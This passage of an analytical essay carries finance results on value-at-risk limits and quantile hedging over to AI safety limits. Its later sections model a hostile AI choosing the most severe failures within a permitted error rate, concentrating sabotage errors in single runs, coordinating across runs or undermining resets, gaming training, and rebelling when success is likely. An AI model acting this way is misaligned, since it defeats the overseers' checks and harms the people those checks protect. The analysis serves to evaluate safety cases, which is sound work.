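The left-hand side is the present value of all shortfalls, which is the cost of insuring against them. For each unit of probability, an investor who falls 1 short of the floor in some scenario saves ξ and uses up ξ of the cap. The saving per unit of the cap is therefore the same in every scenario, whereas under the probability limit the saving per unit of probability is greatest in the worst scenarios.

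The investor still falls below the floor in the scenarios that are most expensive to insure, but now buys partial insurance against them. In those scenarios, the cap acts like a uniform discount on insurance, and Basak and Shapiro prove that the discount is always large enough to leave the investor at least as wealthy as with no limit. The incentive to gamble before the final date also disappears, because wealth no longer drops suddenly at a cut-off. The investor never puts a larger fraction of wealth into stocks than an investor with no limit would.

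For the same example, with the cap L at 0.01, their formulas give these results:

| | No limit | 1% limit on probability | Cap on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending below 0.9 | 28% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of scenarios | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Average shortfall over all scenarios | 0.051 | 0.0055 | 0.0041 |

Under the cap, the investor fails about three times as often as under the probability limit but loses less than half as much in the worst scenarios. The investor also ends up with about 1 per cent less wealth in good times.

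Basak and Shapiro compare the two rules for 81 combinations of risk aversion, time horizon, ε and L. Losses under the probability limit range from 1.01 to about 16 times those under the cap, and in 40 of the combinations they are at least twice as large. Basak and Shapiro describe the typical range as two to ten times, but for the most risk-averse investors they consider, the ratio reaches two in only 3 of 27 cases. These ratios cover only the scenarios that the probability limit leaves uninsured, where the cap has the greatest advantage, so they don't show that total losses are two to ten times as large.

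The cap depends on weighting losses by state price. If it applied to plain average losses instead, a shortfall of 1 would use the same amount of the allowance in every scenario of equal probability, while the money saved would still rise with the state price. In extremely expensive scenarios, the investor would end up poorer than with no limit. Basak and Shapiro report that this version changes their ratios only slightly, because such scenarios are extraordinarily rare in their examples, but a regulator dealing with fatter tails could not assume they are that rare.

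### Covering a debt with too little capital

A related theorem, from Föllmer and Leukert's *Quantile Hedging* (1999), concerns the seller of a financial contract who will owe an amount H that depends on how the market turns out. In a complete market, a seller with enough capital can trade so as to have exactly H in every scenario, which is called a perfect hedge. The theorem addresses which scenarios a seller with less capital should cover to have the best chance of being able to pay H.

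They use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem about choosing which experimental results should count as evidence against a hypothesis. The researcher wants these results to be as probable as possible if the hypothesis is false, but must not let the chance of a false alarm exceed a cap. Under the lemma, the researcher divides each result's probability if the hypothesis is false by its probability if the hypothesis is true, then adds results, starting with the highest ratio, until the chance of a false alarm reaches the cap.

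Föllmer and Leukert replace the cap on false alarms with the seller's capital. Covering a scenario costs ξH per unit of probability, so the seller should cover scenarios in ascending order of ξH until the money runs out. A seller who wants the cheapest hedge with a failure probability of at most ε starts from a perfect hedge and gives up the scenarios with the highest ξH first.

Suppose the contract is a call option, which pays the amount by which a share's price exceeds a set level on a set date. There are four scenarios, and the interest rate is zero.

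| Share price | Probability | State price | Amount owed | Cost of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 40% | 1.00 | 10 | 4 |
| High | 10% | 0.80 | 50 | 4 |
| Very high | 2% | 0.50 | 400 | 4 |

A perfect hedge costs 12, and the seller has 8, enough to cover any two of the three scenarios in which it owes anything. Covering the middle price costs 10 per unit of probability, the high price 40 and the very high price 200. The most reliable hedge therefore leaves the very high price uncovered. It succeeds 98 per cent of the time, but when it fails the seller is 400 short, so the average shortfall is 8. If the same 2 per cent of failures fell at random across the scenarios in which the seller owes something, the average shortfall would be about 0.65, so the selection factor is about 12.

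(The costs in the example fit the capital exactly. Where they don't, the lemma has the seller cover part of the debt in the borderline scenario.)

Föllmer and Leukert also work through an example using the Black-Scholes model, the standard mathematical description of share prices. The contract runs for ten years on an extremely volatile share. Accepting a 1 per cent chance of failure reduces the capital required by 25 per cent, and accepting 10 per cent reduces it by 67 per cent. Under the example's assumptions, however, the 1 per cent of outcomes that the seller leaves uncovered account for about 80 per cent of the total payment the seller should expect to make.

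But the seller sometimes covers the largest payments. A call option pays most when shares are doing well, and a dollar to be paid in those scenarios costs little in advance. If the share's expected growth is high enough relative to its volatility, state prices fall faster than the payments rise. The seller then covers the very largest payments and leaves a band of somewhat smaller ones uncovered. So even within finance, the scenarios with the largest losses are not necessarily the most expensive to protect.

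### Counting the size of the shortfall

Föllmer and Leukert point out themselves that their hedge invites criticism because it ignores the size of the shortfall. Their sequel, *Efficient Hedging* (2000), replaces the probability of failure with a weighted average of shortfalls. If V is the value of the hedge on the final date, the seller minimizes

$$E\big[\max(H-V,\,0)^p\big].$$

The exponent p expresses the seller's attitude to large shortfalls. With p at 1, the seller minimizes the average shortfall. Each unit of capital reduces that average most where the state price is lowest, regardless of how much is owed. In the four-scenario example, the seller therefore covers the high and very high prices and leaves the middle one uncovered. The seller now fails 40 per cent of the time, 20 times as often as before, but is never more than 10 short, and the average shortfall falls from 8 to 4. Föllmer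 and Leukert find a similar reversal for a call option in the Black-Scholes model. The most reliable hedge can drop all payments above some share price, whereas the hedge with the smallest average shortfall covers only payments above some share price.

When p is greater than 1, large shortfalls count disproportionately, so the seller spreads the shortage across outcomes. As p grows without limit, the best hedge approaches one that falls short by a fixed amount c when the debt is at least c, and by the whole debt when it is smaller. In the example, c is about 8.2, so the seller falls short whenever anything is owed, which happens 52 per cent of the time, but never by more than 8.2.

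When p is below 1, the seller is risk-seeking and prefers one huge shortfall to several moderate ones with the same average. Föllmer and Leukert prove that the original hedge, which has the highest probability of success, is the limit as p falls to zero. Someone who judges a plan only by its probability of failure therefore chooses as an extremely risk-seeking person would.

### When many investors have the same limit

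These results take market prices as given. If many investors follow the same rule, their trading changes those prices, and the overall effect may be different. Basak and Shapiro model a market in which only some investors have a VaR limit, and find that the limit makes share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones.

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), reach a more favourable conclusion about the limit. They remove two features of Basak and Shapiro's model that they consider unrealistic: all investors drop the limit on the same known date, which makes prices jump, and everyone's wealth falls to zero by the end. In their main examples, where half the investors have a limit, share prices are usually less volatile, and severe losses across the market are less likely, than if no investor had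 one.

Berkelaar and colleagues conclude that the limit stabilizes the market for most settings but can worsen very rare catastrophes. When ε is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, returns worse than −25 per cent become more likely than in an unregulated market. A very high floor, at 99 per cent of initial wealth, has the same effect on returns worse than −30 per cent. The risk of extreme losses also rises when investors spend much of their wealth along the way, because the floor is then harder to reach. They attribute all three effects to gambling by investors who have fallen behind.

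In this model, the market as a whole can become safer even though each investor with a limit still leaves the worst scenarios uninsured, because these investors also take less risk in ordinary times. The result is consistent with the theorem about the individual investor, which the model uses.

Sudden crashes may be another exception. Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move continuously, but Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add jumps in the share price and let the investor buy options against them. They find that when the market charges a premium for bearing crash risk, an investor with a VaR limit moves closer to full portfolio insurance before the final date, which they say alleviates the problem. They also find that an investor who ignores the possibility of jumps leaves too many scenarios uninsured and breaks the limit.

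The evidence is weak, because the paper is an unfinished draft that still contains its authors' notes, and its figures partly support the opposite conclusion. The final plan has the same three groups as before, and the worst scenarios stay uninsured. Without a crash premium, the investor in the paper's example has 89 per cent as much wealth in those scenarios as an investor with no limit. When the market prices crashes as if they were twice as frequent as they are, the figure falls to 75 per cent, because insuring the intermediate scenarios becomes more expensive and leaves less money for the worst ones.

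Limits that apply repeatedly may pose a more substantial challenge. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Cuoco, He and Isaenko, which found that a VaR limit doesn't necessarily cause harm if the regulator keeps re-evaluating it as the portfolio changes. But Basak and Shapiro report that repeated limits leave the structure of their solution intact, though they don't publish the details. The results may differ because the models update the limit differently.

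### From the investor to an AI planner

The ranking rule, the central step in these proofs, doesn't need a stock market. It does assume that the planner can protect each scenario separately, which a complete market guarantees. An AI often has to use the same precaution for many scenarios, which makes the selection coarser but doesn't prevent it. Föllmer and Leukert extend their theorem to markets where a perfect hedge isn't always available, and a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma still determines what the seller covers.

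In Basak and Shapiro's model, the scenarios that are most expensive to insure are also those in which the investor is poorest, because state prices are high when the whole economy is doing badly. This link between cost and severity doesn't necessarily hold outside a market. The warehouse robot, for example, gained most from its mildest failures.

The finding that all investors abandon the same scenarios also depends on everyone facing the same market prices. AI systems from different companies would leave the same scenarios unprotected only if protection cost them similar amounts. Competing firms that run similar power grids face similar costs, so their AI systems could all fail in the same cold week.

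The figure of 101 to 110 per cent is a poor guide to AI for two reasons. First, it compares an investor under the limit with one who has no limit but is already careful because the losses are his own. With logarithmic utility, no saving would persuade him to risk ending with nothing. An AI whose objective leaves out the harm has no such restraint. Second, the increase over 100 per cent comes entirely from the investor's fixed budget. The ranking rule has no budget, and an AI without a limit allows failure in every scenario where it is profitable, so adding a limit can only reduce the harm. A limit could still make the worst scenarios worse if protection depends on a scarce resource, such as repair crews. If the AI sends more crews to common faults to meet the limit, fewer remain for a rare and much larger fault.

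All these models also assume that scenarios differ in importance only because of the money involved. An investor with 0.40 left is equally unhappy whether a war or a bank failure caused the loss. If an AI cares which harms occur, and not only what it gains by allowing them, how much it must give up to protect against each scenario no longer determines alone which ones it leaves unprotected.

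## When the AI itself has a preference about which harms occur

The failures that a limit permits can occur at random, as when a part wears out. They can depend on reward, as under the ranking rule, where an AI that is indifferent to harm lets the most profitable scenarios fail. Or an AI that wants particular outcomes can choose which failures occur, even if it doesn't want harm for its own sake. For example, an AI that wanted control of a power company might accept whatever damage came with getting it.

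### How strong the preference must be

Suppose an AI values one unit of severity at β units of reward. It is indifferent to harm if β is zero, likes harm if β is positive and dislikes it if β is negative. Letting scenario i fail is then worth

$$g_i + \beta S_i$$

per unit of allowance, where g_i is the conditional gain and S_i is the harm that the scenario would do if it failed. The AI lets scenarios fail in descending order of this sum, as long as the sum is positive.

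A very small β can change the order in which the AI lets scenarios fail. In the earlier three-scenario example with the gains swapped, the mildest scenario, A, has a gain of 100, and the worst, C, has a gain of 1 and a severity of 10,000. An indifferent AI lets only A fail, and the expected harm is 0.01. If β is 0.02, C is worth 201 to the AI and A only about 100, so it lets C fail first and the expected harm rises to about 10.

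A slight dislike of harm has just as large an effect in the other direction. With the original gains, where C has a gain of 100, a β of −0.02 lowers the value of letting C fail to −100, so the AI protects C and the expected harm drops from 10.09 to 0.09. When severities differ by much more than gains do, even a weak preference determines whether the most extreme scenarios fail.

### The most harm that a limit permits

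The worst case is an AI that cares only about doing harm. As before, let x_i be the share of occasions on which it lets scenario i fail. It has to solve

$$\max_x \sum_i p_i S_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le \varepsilon,\quad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

This is the optimizer's problem from before, with severity in place of gain. The AI therefore lets the most severe scenario fail, then the next, until the allowance runs out. These scenarios are the worst fraction ε of all scenarios, and their average severity is by definition the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The largest expected harm is therefore

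$$\varepsilon \times \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(S).$$

S is now potential severity, the harm that each scenario would do if it failed, whether or not the AI lets it.

To check that no other plan does more harm, pick any cut-off c of zero or more. The severity of a failing scenario is at most c plus the amount by which it exceeds c, so

$$\sum_i p_i x_i S_i \;\le\; \varepsilon c + E[\max(S-c,\,0)].$$

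This holds for every c, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side. By the formula for CVaR, that minimum is ε times CVaR.

In the three-scenario example, the CVaR at 1 per cent is 1,009, so the maximum expected harm is 10.09. An indifferent AI with the original gains also reaches this maximum, because its most profitable failures happen to be the most severe. The maximum doesn't depend on the gains, so it applies to any AI that obeys the limit, whatever its preferences.

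Simeone describes CVaR in another way, which fits a hostile AI closely. He writes in terms of utility. With the sign reversed, so that larger numbers mean more harm, CVaR is the highest average severity under any set of scenario probabilities q that satisfies

$$q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\varepsilon}.$$

In robust optimization, an imaginary opponent chooses the reweighted probabilities q to make bad scenarios more common, within limits. Here the AI can be that opponent. If it uses all of the permitted failure probability ε, the probability that a failure is of type i is p_i x_i/ε. Since x_i can't exceed 1, this probability can't exceed p_i/ε, which is also the limit on q_i. Choosing which scenarios fail is therefore the same as choosing q.

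If the limit ε on the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, the AI can make a scenario up to 10,000 times as common among the failures as it is in the world. Simeone notes that the set of allowed reweightings of scenarios grows as ε shrinks. A stricter limit therefore permits fewer failures but lets the AI be more selective about which ones occur.

### Why tightening the limit may help only a little

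The cost of that selectivity depends on how quickly very severe scenarios become rare. A Pareto distribution is a standard model for quantities whose largest values are far above the average. The probability that severity exceeds s is

$$P(S > s) = \left(\frac{s_{\min}}{s}\right)^{a}, \qquad s \ge s_{\min},$$

where s_min is the smallest severity. The lower the exponent a, the more common the extremes. The average is finite only if a is greater than 1.

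Setting the probability equal to ε gives the severity at which the worst fraction ε begins, s_min ε^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution, the average of all values above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times that threshold. The CVaR is therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(S) = \frac{a}{a-1}\, s_{\min}\, \varepsilon^{-1/a},$$

and the average over all scenarios is the same expression without the last factor. If every scenario could fail, random failures would do an expected harm of ε times that average. Dividing the worst case by this gives

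$$\text{selection factor} = \varepsilon^{-1/a}.$$

When a is 1.5 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 464. The harm the AI can choose is proportional to ε^(1 − 1/a), so for this value of a, cutting ε tenfold reduces that harm only by a factor of about 2.15.

| Exponent a | Selection factor at ε = 1 in 10,000 | Reduction in chosen harm from a tenfold cut in ε | Cut in ε needed to reduce chosen harm tenfold |
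|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2,154 | 1.5 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.5 | 464 | 2.15 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 100 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 22 | 4.6 times | 32 times |

Suppose the mildest scenario kills one person and a is 1.5, so that the average scenario kills three. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, a hostile AI picks failures that each kill at least 464 people, and 1,392 on average. If the regulator tightens the limit to 1 in 100,000, there are a tenth as many failures, but they kill about 6,460 people on average. The expected toll falls from 0.139 to 0.065. With random failures, the same change would cut it from 0.0003 to 0.00003.

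Tightening ε never makes the worst case worse, and even a loose limit can prevent much of the harm. In this example, an AI that could let every scenario fail would kill three people on average, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 prevents at least 95 per cent of that harm. But worst-case harm falls much more slowly than ε. To reduce it tenfold, the verifier would have to certify a failure probability a thousand times lower, so a regulator who assumed that a tenfold cut in ε made the system ten times safer would greatly overestimate the benefit.

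The exponents in the table are illustrations, not estimates for AI. If the probability of scenarios fell much faster with severity, as in an exponential distribution, the selection factor at ε = 1 in 10,000 would be only about 10, and cutting ε tenfold would reduce the chosen harm about eightfold. If severity has a maximum, the chosen harm also becomes proportional to ε once ε is small enough for the AI to fill it entirely with scenarios of maximum severity. With a = 1.5, though, a maximum of 8 billion deaths changes the chosen harm at ε = 1 in 10,000 by less than 0.1 per cent.

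### When a low error rate is enough

An error rate is reassuring if a few errors, whichever they are, don't matter much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated this condition formally in 2021 and called such situations low-stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition as one of the main supports for its argument.

A situation is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what it has done. If an AI answers 10,000 customer queries a day, can lose at most 50 dollars on each and is retrained every night, it can lose at most 500,000 dollars before anyone corrects it, which a large company would survive. An AI that operates a dam is not in a low-stakes situation,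 because one decision could drown a town.

In a low-stakes situation, developers can learn from mistakes as they occur. If they also have a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what its developers intend, is at most of the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

When T quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that remain after training, at a rate ε′:

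$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'\,T.$$

The added term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the loss per decision never falls below ρε′. This is the earlier limit εM with ρ as the maximum severity M, and it counts every remaining error as the worst possible one. If ρ is 50 dollars and one answer in a thousand is wrong, the term is at most 5 cents per query. If ρ is the loss of a town, the term may be intolerable at any error rate developers can reach.

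Outside low-stakes situations, retraining comes too late. *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, and argues that ordinary machine learning typically can't avoid such events reliably without strong statistical assumptions. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that training for good average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events. Developers search for inputs that trigger such events, but there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

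*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that making individual failures very rare doesn't solve alignment in practice, because a system that people use millions of times will still fail often. Most of these failures may be trivial if they occur at random, but an AI that chooses its failures might need only one to cause the harm it prefers.

Low-stakes decisions can also add up to a disaster. If nobody can evaluate an AI's work, it could make thousands of slightly harmful decisions, and retraining wouldn't correct them because the developers wouldn't recognize them as mistakes.

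### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the AI through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards whichever argues more convincingly. If training works as hoped, the AI answers or acts wrongly in at most a fraction ε of cases.

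They don't assume that these errors are harmless or random. Since they have no good way to tell where the judging fails or what the resulting errors would do, their worst-case calculation assumes a hostile AI and treats every error as having the worst possible outcome. They then try to show that the AI can't do much with a few errors. The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers check the paper and reset the data centre. Successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in one run, and the error rate is supposed to be too low for that.

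Whether an error rate is too low for sabotage depends on how the errors are distributed among runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the limit is one error per 1,000 actions, and sabotage takes ten errors. If errors occur independently at that rate, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But if the limit applies only to the average over many runs, the AI could make ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others. Sabotage would then succeed in 10 per cent of runs at the same error rate. The limit has to hold within each run to rule this out.

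Buhl and colleagues recognize a similar weakness between runs. Their argument works only if the AI can't coordinate across runs, since it could otherwise spread the necessary errors over several of them. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, but they note that it might not be enough, because the AI could interfere with the reset, or copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

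They also offer a reason for optimism outside low-stakes situations. Human judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, so that the errors left after training are inconsequential. Failure and severity would then be negatively related in the earlier covariance formula. This is plausible for accidents, since people tend to check important things more carefully. For an AI that chooses its errors, though, a lower average severity isn't enough, because the AI could choose the most severe error that the judges still miss.

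In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch works only in low-stakes situations and that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think it is useful partly for earlier systems, which could do important safety research under careful restrictions. In the comments on the forum version, one reader doubted even this, expecting the AIs to persuade people to release them. Marie_DB, a co-author, replied that the low-stakes claim was the sketch's "weakest part" and a stop-gap. She was more optimistic than the reader that there would be a period in which other safeguards could deal with such problems.

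### What the AI has to know

To choose the worst failures, an AI has to know before it acts how severe they would be, not only what it would gain from them.

The value of this knowledge can be calculated. Suppose the AI sees some signal Z, such as a sensor reading, that is related to severity. The best it can do is to rank situations by their expected severity given the signal, so the most harm it can choose is

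$$\varepsilon \times \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(E[S \mid Z]\big).$$

An AI with an imperfect signal of severity can never choose more expected harm than it could with perfect knowledge, because averaging over scenarios that it can't distinguish removes some of the extremes. If the signal is uninformative, every situation has the same expected severity and the selection factor is 1, so a hostile AI does no more expected harm than random failures would.

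An AI that only partly knows how severe each scenario is can still be dangerous. In the Pareto example with a at 1.5, suppose the AI can recognize the worst 1 per cent of scenarios but can't tell those scenarios apart. It would put all its failures there, and the selection factor would be about 22, compared with 464 for an AI that could distinguish every scenario. The factor stays at 22 as the regulator lowers ε below 1 per cent, so each tenfold cut in ε reduces the chosen harm tenfold. Tightening the limit works poorly only while the AI can still distinguish between the scenarios inside the allowance.

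More capable systems would presumably predict consequences better, so a selection factor estimated for one system may be too low for its successor, even if both have the same certificate.

The AI must also be able to act on what it knows. If a component fails for purely physical reasons, knowing which failures would be severe doesn't help the AI cause them. Unless something outside the AI enforces the limit, the AI also has to know roughly how much allowance it has left, because it would break the limit if it overestimated and do less harm than it could if it underestimated. If an external filter enforces the limit, the AI can propose what it prefers without knowing ε, and the filter will block whatever exceeds the threshold.

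### Whether the guarantee covers a hostile AI

The worst-case harm of ε times CVaR already assumes that the AI keeps the probability of harm to at most ε. A sound guarantee that this limit holds under every policy, including a hostile one, therefore does not reduce that worst case.

Many guarantees also don't hold for every policy. The error rate in the debate safety case, for example, depends on training having worked. An AI could undermine the argument by avoiding certain strategies during training so that training wouldn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call for evidence that this hasn't happened and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. Another commenter on the forum version argued that ruling out this behavior completely would be almost as hard as the alignment problem itself.

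Even a proof that covers every policy depends on its assumptions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that the guarantees in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework are conditional on the chosen specification and world model. If the world model is wrong about a few unusual situations, a system that fails at random will rarely end up in them, but a hostile AI that knew about the mistake could cause them deliberately.

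Limits that apply separately to each situation are much better protection than an overall average. Suppose the verifier can tell apart every situation that the AI can, and requires the probability of harm to be at most ε in each. Then no x_i can exceed ε, and

$$\sum_i p_i x_i S_i \le \varepsilon \sum_i p_i S_i.$$

The right-hand side is the expected harm from random failures, so the AI gains nothing by being selective. It can't save the allowance from quiet days and use it in an emergency. But if the AI can make distinctions that the verifier can't, it can still concentrate its failures on the worst cases within each of the verifier's categories. The selection factor therefore depends on how much more the AI knows than the verifier.

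This result takes the severity in each situation as fixed, but an AI can often choose between actions that risk different harms. The filter of Bengio and colleagues evaluates each proposed action separately and in the same way whoever proposes it, so an action is no more likely to pass because a hostile agent proposed it. But because the filter ignores severity, a hostile agent can propose whichever action below the threshold risks the most severe harm.

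Buhl and colleagues suggest that a theorem establishing a very low error rate should, in practice, also make people more confident that the system isn't badly misaligned. This is partly right, because many kinds of misaligned system would fail often, and a low rate rules those out. But it can't rule out a system that fails only when failure serves its aims, since such a system may have few good opportunities to fail.

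### Whether a risk-averse AI would decline the gamble

An AI might want something but be unwilling to gamble for it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. People could then pay it to cooperate, even if it had the wrong goals.

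Forethought recommends a utility function of the form

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than a modest fortune. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion would succeed half the time, and failure would leave the AI with nothing. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised, an offer of about 394 dollars is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that simply maximized expected resources would want more than half the universe, even if it were sure of being paid.

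The necessary payment is tiny when a gamble has very poor odds. If a rebellion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the AI is sure of its pay, the same formula gives a payment of about one cent. With α at 0.000001, which makes the AI nearly indifferent to risk in small bets, the payment is about 100 dollars. A risk-averse AI would therefore turn down a large gamble that is very unlikely to succeed.

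But even if the probability of harm is limited to 1 in 10,000, the AI may recognize the rare case in which a rebellion is nearly certain to succeed. It can then cooperate and collect its pay in the other 9,999 cases, and rebel in that one at little risk. Risk aversion rules out most attempts, but not those most likely to succeed. Suppose the AI has been promised 1,000 dollars and thinks it is 99 per cent likely to get the money. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it will rebel only if it thinks success is more than about 99 per cent likely.

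Forethought acknowledges that payment won't deter AIs powerful enough to be almost certain of success. Its argument concerns earlier, less powerful AIs that could still fail. These AIs would also have reason to suspect that an apparent opportunity was a test, which would lower their estimate of success. Under this utility function, a drop of a few percentage points can be enough to change their decision.

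If an AI is certain to succeed in whichever scenario it chooses, being risk-averse about the size of the result doesn't affect how it ranks the scenarios. An AI that values 10,000 units only twice as much as 100 still prefers the 10,000. Risk aversion can change its choice only when there is a chance of ending up with less.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Forethought compares a 51 per cent chance of a 394-dollar payment for cooperating with a 99 per cent chance of stealing 10 dollars. An AI with α at 0.01 cooperates, but a much more risk-averse one steals the 10 dollars because the theft is more likely to succeed. Such thefts would count as much toward a limit on the probability of harm as disasters would, though they would do far less damage.

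Cooperating can be a gamble for an AI that expects its developers to replace it, because it may think it will lose everything. Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, considers a case in which honest advice has a 99 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe and rebellion has a 50 per cent chance. He argues that a risk-averse AI could still prefer honesty if it had at least a 49.5 per cent chance of first getting some of what it wanted. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could make some immediately. He thinks almost all goals allow something similar.

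A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so no failed attempts would serve as warnings. The authors replied that an AI could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* suggested that takeover attempts with very little chance of success might even reduce the overall risk by exposing misaligned systems early. When the same argument came up in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reply was that, on the figures under discussion, these attempts would need more than a 1 per cent chance of success, which is a large risk to accept for a warning.

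The Effective Altruism Forum commenter also doubted that training an AI to be cautious would work in the case where it matters most, when the AI has very bad goals. Developers would train the AI to have good goals too, and the commenter found it somewhat implausible that the training would succeed at caution after failing at goals. Forethought answers that risk aversion is an easier target than good goals, because many degrees of it would be enough and developers can reward it accurately.

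## Bounds that count severity, and how an optimizer responds to each

Making an AI risk-averse changes its objective. A regulator can instead leave the objective alone and make the limit count severity. An optimizer will respond to the new limit as it did to the old one, by looking for the failures that bring the most reward per unit of allowance. Which failures those are depends on how the limit measures harm.

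### The three scenarios under other limits

In the earlier example, scenario A has a probability of 2 per cent, a conditional gain of 1 and a severity of 1. The corresponding figures are 0.9 per cent, 5 and 10 for B, and 0.1 per cent, 100 and 10,000 for C. When the probability of harm may not exceed 1 per cent, the optimizer lets B and C fail every time.

Suppose the regulator instead caps expected harm at 0.1. Letting scenario i fail now uses p_i S_i of the allowance instead of p_i, so the reward per unit of allowance is

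$$\frac{g_i}{S_i}.$$

This ratio is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C, which reverses the earlier order. The optimizer lets A fail every time, which uses 0.02 of the bound. It uses the remaining 0.08 to let B fail on eight occasions out of nine, and it always protects C.

Under a cap of 10 on the CVaR, the average severity over the worst 1 per cent of scenarios, the optimizer lets A and B fail every time, which brings the average to 9.1. It uses the rest of the cap to let C fail about once in every 1,100 times it arises.

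The regulator can also cap both the probability of harm at 1 per cent and expected harm at 0.1. The optimizer then lets B fail every time, A about one time in 20, and C again about one time in 1,100.

| Limit | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Average severity, worst 1% | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at most 1% | 1% | 10.09 | 1,009 | 0.145 |
| Expected harm at most 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.060 |
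| CVaR over the worst 1% at most 10 | 2.9% | 0.119 | 10 | 0.065 |
| Probability at most 1% and expected harm at most 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.046 |

All three replacements cut expected harm by a factor of 85 or more. The caps on expected harm limit the total directly, so a hostile AI could do no better against them by choosing particular scenarios.

But each cap has a drawback. Under the cap on expected harm, harm happens almost three times as often. The cap also allows catastrophe when the gain is large enough. If C's gain were above 10,000, C would outrank A, and the optimizer would use the whole allowance on C, causing a harm of 10,000 with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Basak and Shapiro's cap on the present value of investors' losses works similarly, with market prices as weights.

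The CVaR cap does not separately limit how often moderate harm occurs. A system that caused harm of severity 10 in every scenario would meet a CVaR cap of 10, although its expected harm would be 100 times the cap on expected harm. In the example, the probability of harm stays at 2.9 per cent only because nothing else can fail.

The combined limit closes both of these gaps, except for the weight assigned to catastrophe. Under it, the AI's expected gain is about a third of what it was under the limit on probability alone.

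### Limits graded by severity

Aviation regulators set a separate probability limit for each class of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes of increasing severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Under the long-standing scheme for large airliners, a major failure condition may have an average probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, a hazardous one 1 in 10 million, and a catastrophic one 1 in a billion.

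The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and gives each a hundredth of the total. The limit therefore depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. If an AI had 10,000 ways to cause a catastrophe and each just met the limit, the total could reach 1 in 100,000 per hour, a hundred times the target.

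Grading also leaves an optimizer free to choose among the harms within each class. The ranking rule still applies to that choice, so where gain rises with severity, the optimizer will pick the worst ones. Suppose an AI is permitted to cause 1 to 9 deaths with a probability of 1 per cent a year, 10 to 99 with 0.1 per cent, 100 to 999 with 0.01 per cent, and 1,000 or more with 0.001 per cent. At the top of their ranges, the three lower classes together allow an expected 0.29 deaths a year. The highest class has no upper limit. If it includes the death of all 8 billion people, it allows an expected 80,000 deaths a year.

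The aviation scheme also sets no upper limit on the severity of its worst category. The training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2023) gives the current definition of a catastrophic failure as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The number of seats on an aeroplane limits most such accidents to a few hundred deaths, but there is no comparable limit on the harm from an AI that runs a power grid or designs viruses.

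A regulator can close the top class by replacing the steps with a continuous line:

$$P(S \ge N) \le \frac{C}{N}\quad\text{for every } N \ge 1.$$

Here N is a number of deaths and C is the permitted probability of at least one death. Engineers call this a frequency-consequence line. The line drops tenfold in probability for each tenfold increase in deaths, so on a chart with logarithmic axes it has a slope of one (ignoring the sign).

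An AI that used the whole line would do the same expected harm in every tenfold band of severity, because

$$\int_N^{10N} n\,\frac{C}{n^2}\,dn = C\ln 10.$$

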